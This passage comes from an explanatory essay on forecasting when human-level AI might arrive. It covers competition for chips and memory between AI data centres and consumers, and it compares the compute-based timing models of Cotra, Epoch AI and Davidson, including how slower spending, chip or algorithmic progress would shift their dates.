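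The small share means that Nvidia would lose little revenue if it neglected gamers, though they don't necessarily buy less than they did in 2020. When gaming cards and accelerators compete for the same engineers or factory space, the company has a strong reason to favour accelerators. Second Thoughts points out that semiconductor factories can easily switch from one chip design to another. This helped AI companies when most GPUs went into gaming computers, and now it lets them outbid consumers for the same factories.

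AI accelerators and consumer devices also compete for memory production. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, and they also make the high-bandwidth memory in accelerators. Micron has estimated that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary memory. By that estimate, the 288 gigabytes in one GB300 use about as much silicon as 864 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 54 personal computers with 16 gigabytes each.

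A small shift towards AI can therefore cause a large shortage elsewhere. If a manufacturer moves a fifth of its silicon from ordinary to high-bandwidth memory, it makes 20% less memory for computers and phones, but the memory it gains for AI equals only about 7% of its former output. New factories take years to build, so buyers compete for what is left. Prices of memory for home computers more than doubled in the last months of 2025. That December, Micron announced it would stop selling Crucial memory to consumers so it could supply larger customers in faster-growing markets.

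AI spending can thus make the first system arrive earlier and the home system later. A household that wants to run a larger model mainly needs more memory, and it competes with data centres to buy it. Better methods can offset this by fitting more ability into 32 gigabytes, as they did in the months before August 2025. A forecaster who looked only at the price of home computers in 2026 might conclude that AI was slowing down, even though home computers had become more expensive partly because companies were spending so much on AI.

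### Robots and phones

Some machines can't wait for an answer from a data centre. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels almost three metres in a tenth of a second, and its connection may fail in a tunnel. A household robot that catches a falling glass has the same problem. These machines need small, cheap chips that use little power, much like the ones consumers already buy.

Battery capacity and memory speed limit the AI models a phone can run. An RTX 5090 at full power would empty a typical phone battery in about two minutes. A phone that reads 77 gigabytes of memory a second can generate at most 19 tokens a second with a 4-billion-parameter model. One model of that size, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, scored 61 on the science test GPQA Diamond in August 2025, slightly more than the best version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it scored 52 on MMLU-Pro, against Claude's 77, so its science score probably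 overstates its general ability.

Consumer devices therefore matter more for physical work than for the mental work that defines human-level AI. A robot can keep its balance using its own chip while a data centre plans its next hour. An AI that writes contracts or designs experiments can usually wait a second for a reply from a data centre. Cheap onboard chips may help determine when robots take over household chores but have little effect on when the first human-level system appears.

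A mass market for robots could still influence the first system indirectly. Robots might collect data about the physical world that text lacks, and their buyers would pay for more efficient chips, as gamers once did. McCluskey wrote on Bayesian Investor that driverless cars might cause a big boost in GPU sales in the early 2020s. Sales did get a big boost, but mostly from data centres. If robots sell in the hundreds of millions, consumers could again pay for chips that AI developers need, but the first human-level system may already exist by then.

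## What timing models say when one input slows

A timing model estimates when the first human-level system could exist. The forecaster starts with a range of possible values for the effective compute needed to train one, because nobody knows the true figure. She then projects spending, calculation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, and multiplies them to get the effective compute that developers will have each year:

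P(AI by year t) = P(effective compute needed ≤ effective compute available in year t)

If 30% of the range lies below what developers will have in 2035, the model gives a 30% chance by 2035. To see how much one input matters, the forecaster slows its growth and recalculates the dates.

### Three models and their assumptions

Ajeya Cotra built the best-known timing model in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. She asked when someone could afford to train transformative AI, which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes the six comparisons with biology, or anchors, that she used to estimate the compute needed. They range from about 10²⁴ FLOP, the computation a brain does while a person grows up, to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, the computation done by all animal brains over the whole of evolution. She gave 65% of the weight to three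 anchors in between, which estimate the compute needed to train a neural network as powerful as a brain. These estimates are 10³⁰, 10³³ or 10³⁶ FLOP, depending on whether it takes minutes, hours or years to find out if an action worked.

The 10³³ anchor shows how such a model produces a date. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the training run would have cost $10 quadrillion. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years. If both halve every 2.5 years, the cost falls to about $150 billion by 2040. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra thought a company might spend $100 billion on one run by then, so this simplified version gives a date soon after 2040. With all six anchors, Cotra's model gave a 10% chance by 2031 and a median of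 2052.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median estimate from 2050 to 2040. She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, because newer chips were faster, large companies paid less for them, and developers used them more fully than she had assumed. She also reduced the range of abilities she required of the AI, since one that could do most AI research might soon help develop the rest.

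Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, replaces the anchors with a scaling law, a formula for how a language model's prediction error L falls as it gets more parameters N and more training data D:

L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

E is the error that no model can remove, and the other constants come from experiments. The smaller the error, the more text a judge must read to tell the model's writing from a person's. Epoch AI estimated how much compute a model would need before an expert had to read roughly a whole scientific paper to tell the difference. It treated the result as an upper limit and shifted the range downwards, since there may be ways to automate science that take less compute than imitating scientists' writing.

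Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept Cotra's range but replaced the fixed input trends with a model in which research spending improves chips and algorithms, and AI gradually takes over some of that research.

| | Cotra, 2020 | Epoch AI, 2023 | Davidson, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of computation | Halves every 2.5 years | Follows the GPU trend, with up to 250-fold extra from specialised chips | Depends on research by people and AI |
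| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion in 2025, doubling about every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output | $61 million in 2023, growing 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year, up to 0.0137–1.46% of world output | Grows with investment and the share of the world's chips in one run |
| Algorithms | Compute needed halves every 2–3.5 years | About 2.5-fold a year for image recognition, adjusted for other tasks, up to a limit | Depend on research by people and AI |
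| Median date | 2052 | 2029 | 2043 |

Cotra's and Epoch AI's medians are for transformative AI, while Davidson's is for something slightly different, AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as a professional. Epoch AI warns that its result is an extrapolation and doesn't represent its authors' overall view.

### Closing a 10,000-fold gap

Davidson's best guess is that an AI able to do all mental tasks needs 10,000 times the effective compute of one able to do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. He thinks anything from tenfold to a hundred-million-fold is plausible. Suppose developers have to close a 10,000-fold gap, and the inputs grow at rates measured in the past: 2.4-fold a year for spending on a training run, 1.35-fold for calculation per dollar and threefold for algorithms. Effective compute then grows 9.7-fold a year, and the gap closes in:

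log(10,000) / log(2.4 × 1.35 × 3) = 4.1 years

The table shows how long human-level AI takes to arrive if one input slows and the others keep growing at their usual rates. "Half as fast" means that the logarithm of the slowed input grows at half its usual rate.

| Input that slows | Years if it grows half as fast | Years if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation per dollar | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Spending | 5.0 | 6.6 |
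| Algorithms | 5.3 | 7.8 |

If only chips improved, closing the gap would take almost 31 years. Algorithms matter even more if they improve sixfold a year, the higher estimate for recent models. The gap then closes in 3.1 years, or in 3.5 if chips stop improving and 4.4 if spending stops growing. At either rate of algorithmic progress, a halt in chip progress delays closing the gap by less than eight months.

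These calculations treat the inputs as independent, but smaller budgets would also slow research on algorithms and chips, and AI that can do part of that research would speed it up. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, crossing the 10,000-fold gap takes about 12 years if only people do research, but about five if AI helps.

### Cotra's model with slower inputs

The Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament in 2022. Its participants included 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. About 30 of them answered each question that corresponds to an input in Cotra's model, and Hadshar put their median answers into that model.

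| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance of enough compute by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median date | 2050 | About 2090 |

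The superforecasters' answers delayed the median by 40 years, even though they expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. Most of the delay came from their forecasts of slower growth in spending and slower falls in the price of computation, and the spending forecast had the largest effect.

Both of these slower forecasts have done badly so far. GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost about $40 million to train, more than the superforecasters expected for 2024. The record training cost has since risen about twofold a year or faster, and the price of computation has kept halving in less than three years. But the forecasts run to 2050, and spending could still slow enough to make the 8.4-year doubling time look better. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion by 2025 was probably too high.

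Astral Codex Ten ran a milder test that changed several of Cotra's assumptions at once. It limited spending to 0.1% of a country's output instead of 1%, and assumed that the price of computation would halve every 3.5 years. The median forecast moved only from 2052 to about 2065, partly because the test also assumed faster progress in algorithms.

### If algorithms slow down with compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how AI progress would change if a slowdown in compute also slowed the search for better algorithms. It measures progress by time horizon, a statistic from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Between 2019 and 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months.

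In their model, the horizon depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of algorithms A. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A positive β means that algorithms become harder to improve as they get better, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. After a while, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute, then:

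future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

So if compute grows half as fast, a horizon that doubled every seven months will double every 14.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this rule to OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. They assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving at its old rate, so any delay comes from slower spending growth. In their projection, AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability arrives seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

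The model was tested on different sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, since models in the same family use similar methods. The horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, as the theory requires, but levelled off somewhat for the largest models. If the levelling off is real, the delay to week-long tasks grows from two years to seven, but two families are too few to settle whether it is. Allowing for human researchers hardly changes the result, because halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%.

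The same reasoning changes the results of the 10,000-fold example. One estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95, and the example's growth rates imply almost the same ratio of algorithmic progress to compute growth. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, the gap closes in 15.9 years instead of 6.6 when spending growth halts, and in 5.4 years instead of 4.7 when chip progress halts. Treating the inputs as independent therefore understates the delay in both cases, especially when spending growth halts.

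Whitfill and colleagues' model rules out the important possibility that AI researchers could improve algorithms rapidly without more compute. A slowdown after 2028 would also delay fewer milestones if time horizons grow quickly before then. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated a doubling time of 170 days and projected that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years. It expected compute growth to start slowing at about that point, but said AI might by then be speeding up its own development. Horizons have since grown faster. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates by others are about four months.

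### Why a spending surge concentrates the chances

The largest training run can't keep getting 2.4 times more expensive every year, because it would eventually cost more than the world produces. Epoch AI's lower and upper limits on this spending, 0.0137% and 1.46% of world output, came to about $16 billion and $1.7 trillion in 2023. If the largest run costs $500 million in 2026, at that rate it would reach the lower limit in about four years and the upper one in about nine. Once spending reaches the limit, it can grow only as fast as the economy.

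In his comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman argued that human-level AI is therefore most likely to arrive while the surge lasts. Suppose we know so little about how much compute is needed that we give every tenfold increase the same 5% chance of being the one that succeeds. The chance of success in a given year then depends on how much effective compute grows that year.

| Period | Yearly growth in effective compute | Chance of success per year |
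|---|---|---|
| During the surge | 9.7× | 4.9% |
| After it, if algorithms keep their pace | 4.2× | 3.1% |
| After it, if algorithms slow with compute | 1.9× | 1.4% |

The last two rows assume that spending grows 3% a year, in line with the economy. The 5% is invented, but the pattern would be the same with any other figure.

Cotra's revised forecast follows this pattern, with a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The probability added each year falls from almost 4 percentage points in the late 2030s to 1 point in the 2040s. Readers objected that nobody can be sure the surge will end around 2040. A forecaster who is unsure when it will end should make the yearly probability fall more gradually, but it should still fall.

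Davidson's simplest calculation also limits the share of the world's AI chips that developers can use for the largest training run. At first, effective compute in that run grows fivefold a year, partly because the share is rising. Once the share can't rise further, growth falls to about 2.5-fold a year.

Chip prices would matter more once the surge in spending ended. If spending then grew 3% a year and computation per dollar grew 35%, cheaper chips would account for about nine-tenths of the growth in compute.

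### Where the models went wrong

Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Their forecasts of spending and computation per dollar were fairly close. Their largest error was in algorithms, which they expected to improve by 30% a year but improved by about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on the study of networks that matched AlexNet, then assumed slower progress for harder tasks. She had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other major part of the model.

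*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* had made a similar criticism of all three projected inputs: prices, algorithms and spending. Cotra had spent relatively little time on these and most of her time on the compute needed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research also thought the model was overconfident, because it used single values for some of these inputs instead of ranges.

John Crox updated Davidson's model in 2025 and got human-level AI in about 2030. Faster growth rates alone brought the date only to about 2034. Crox also reduced the compute needed from 10³⁶ to about 10³² FLOP, because he judged that the AI of late 2024 could already do a few per cent of AI research tasks. Astral Codex Ten treats the 2030 result as evidence that better growth rates would have fixed the forecast, but the result also depends on that judgement, which is much harder to check than a growth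 rate.

The estimate of how much compute human-level AI needs is still the weakest part of every model. An error of a factor of ten in that estimate moves the date by only about a year during the surge, but by more than three and a half years afterward if algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth. Experience can rule out some low estimates. Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as Cotra's lowest anchor without reaching human level, and Epoch AI adjusted its own range because training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI.

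A more basic objection is that human-level AI may require a new idea, however much compute is available. Yudkowsky doubted that forecasters could express such an idea as a steady gain in efficiency. Davidson acknowledges that his framework assumes developers will reach human-level AI by improving and scaling up existing methods. The framework also leaves out training data and most delays in deploying AI. Astral Codex Ten replies that progress has so far been smooth and measurable, without the kind of break Yudkowsky seemed to predict. This supports the models' account of progress up to 2026, but it can't show that existing methods will reach human-level AI.

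### Forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed scenarios of AI development, has its own model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) places it in the line of work from Cotra through Davidson to GATE. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can do all programming work was 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo expected AI far beyond human ability about a year after his date, and Lifland expected it about two years after his.

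The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' two figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The panel's standard is high, since AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Even so, superforecasters probably expect AGI much sooner than they did in the 2022 tournament, when they gave it only a 13% chance by 2070, though under a different definition.

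Which input to watch depends on which forecast is right. If Kokotajlo is right, human-level AI will probably arrive while spending can still grow faster than the economy, and cheaper chips will have little time to affect the date. If the panel's median is right, most of the wait will come after the surge in spending, when developers will depend mainly on better algorithms and cheaper chips.
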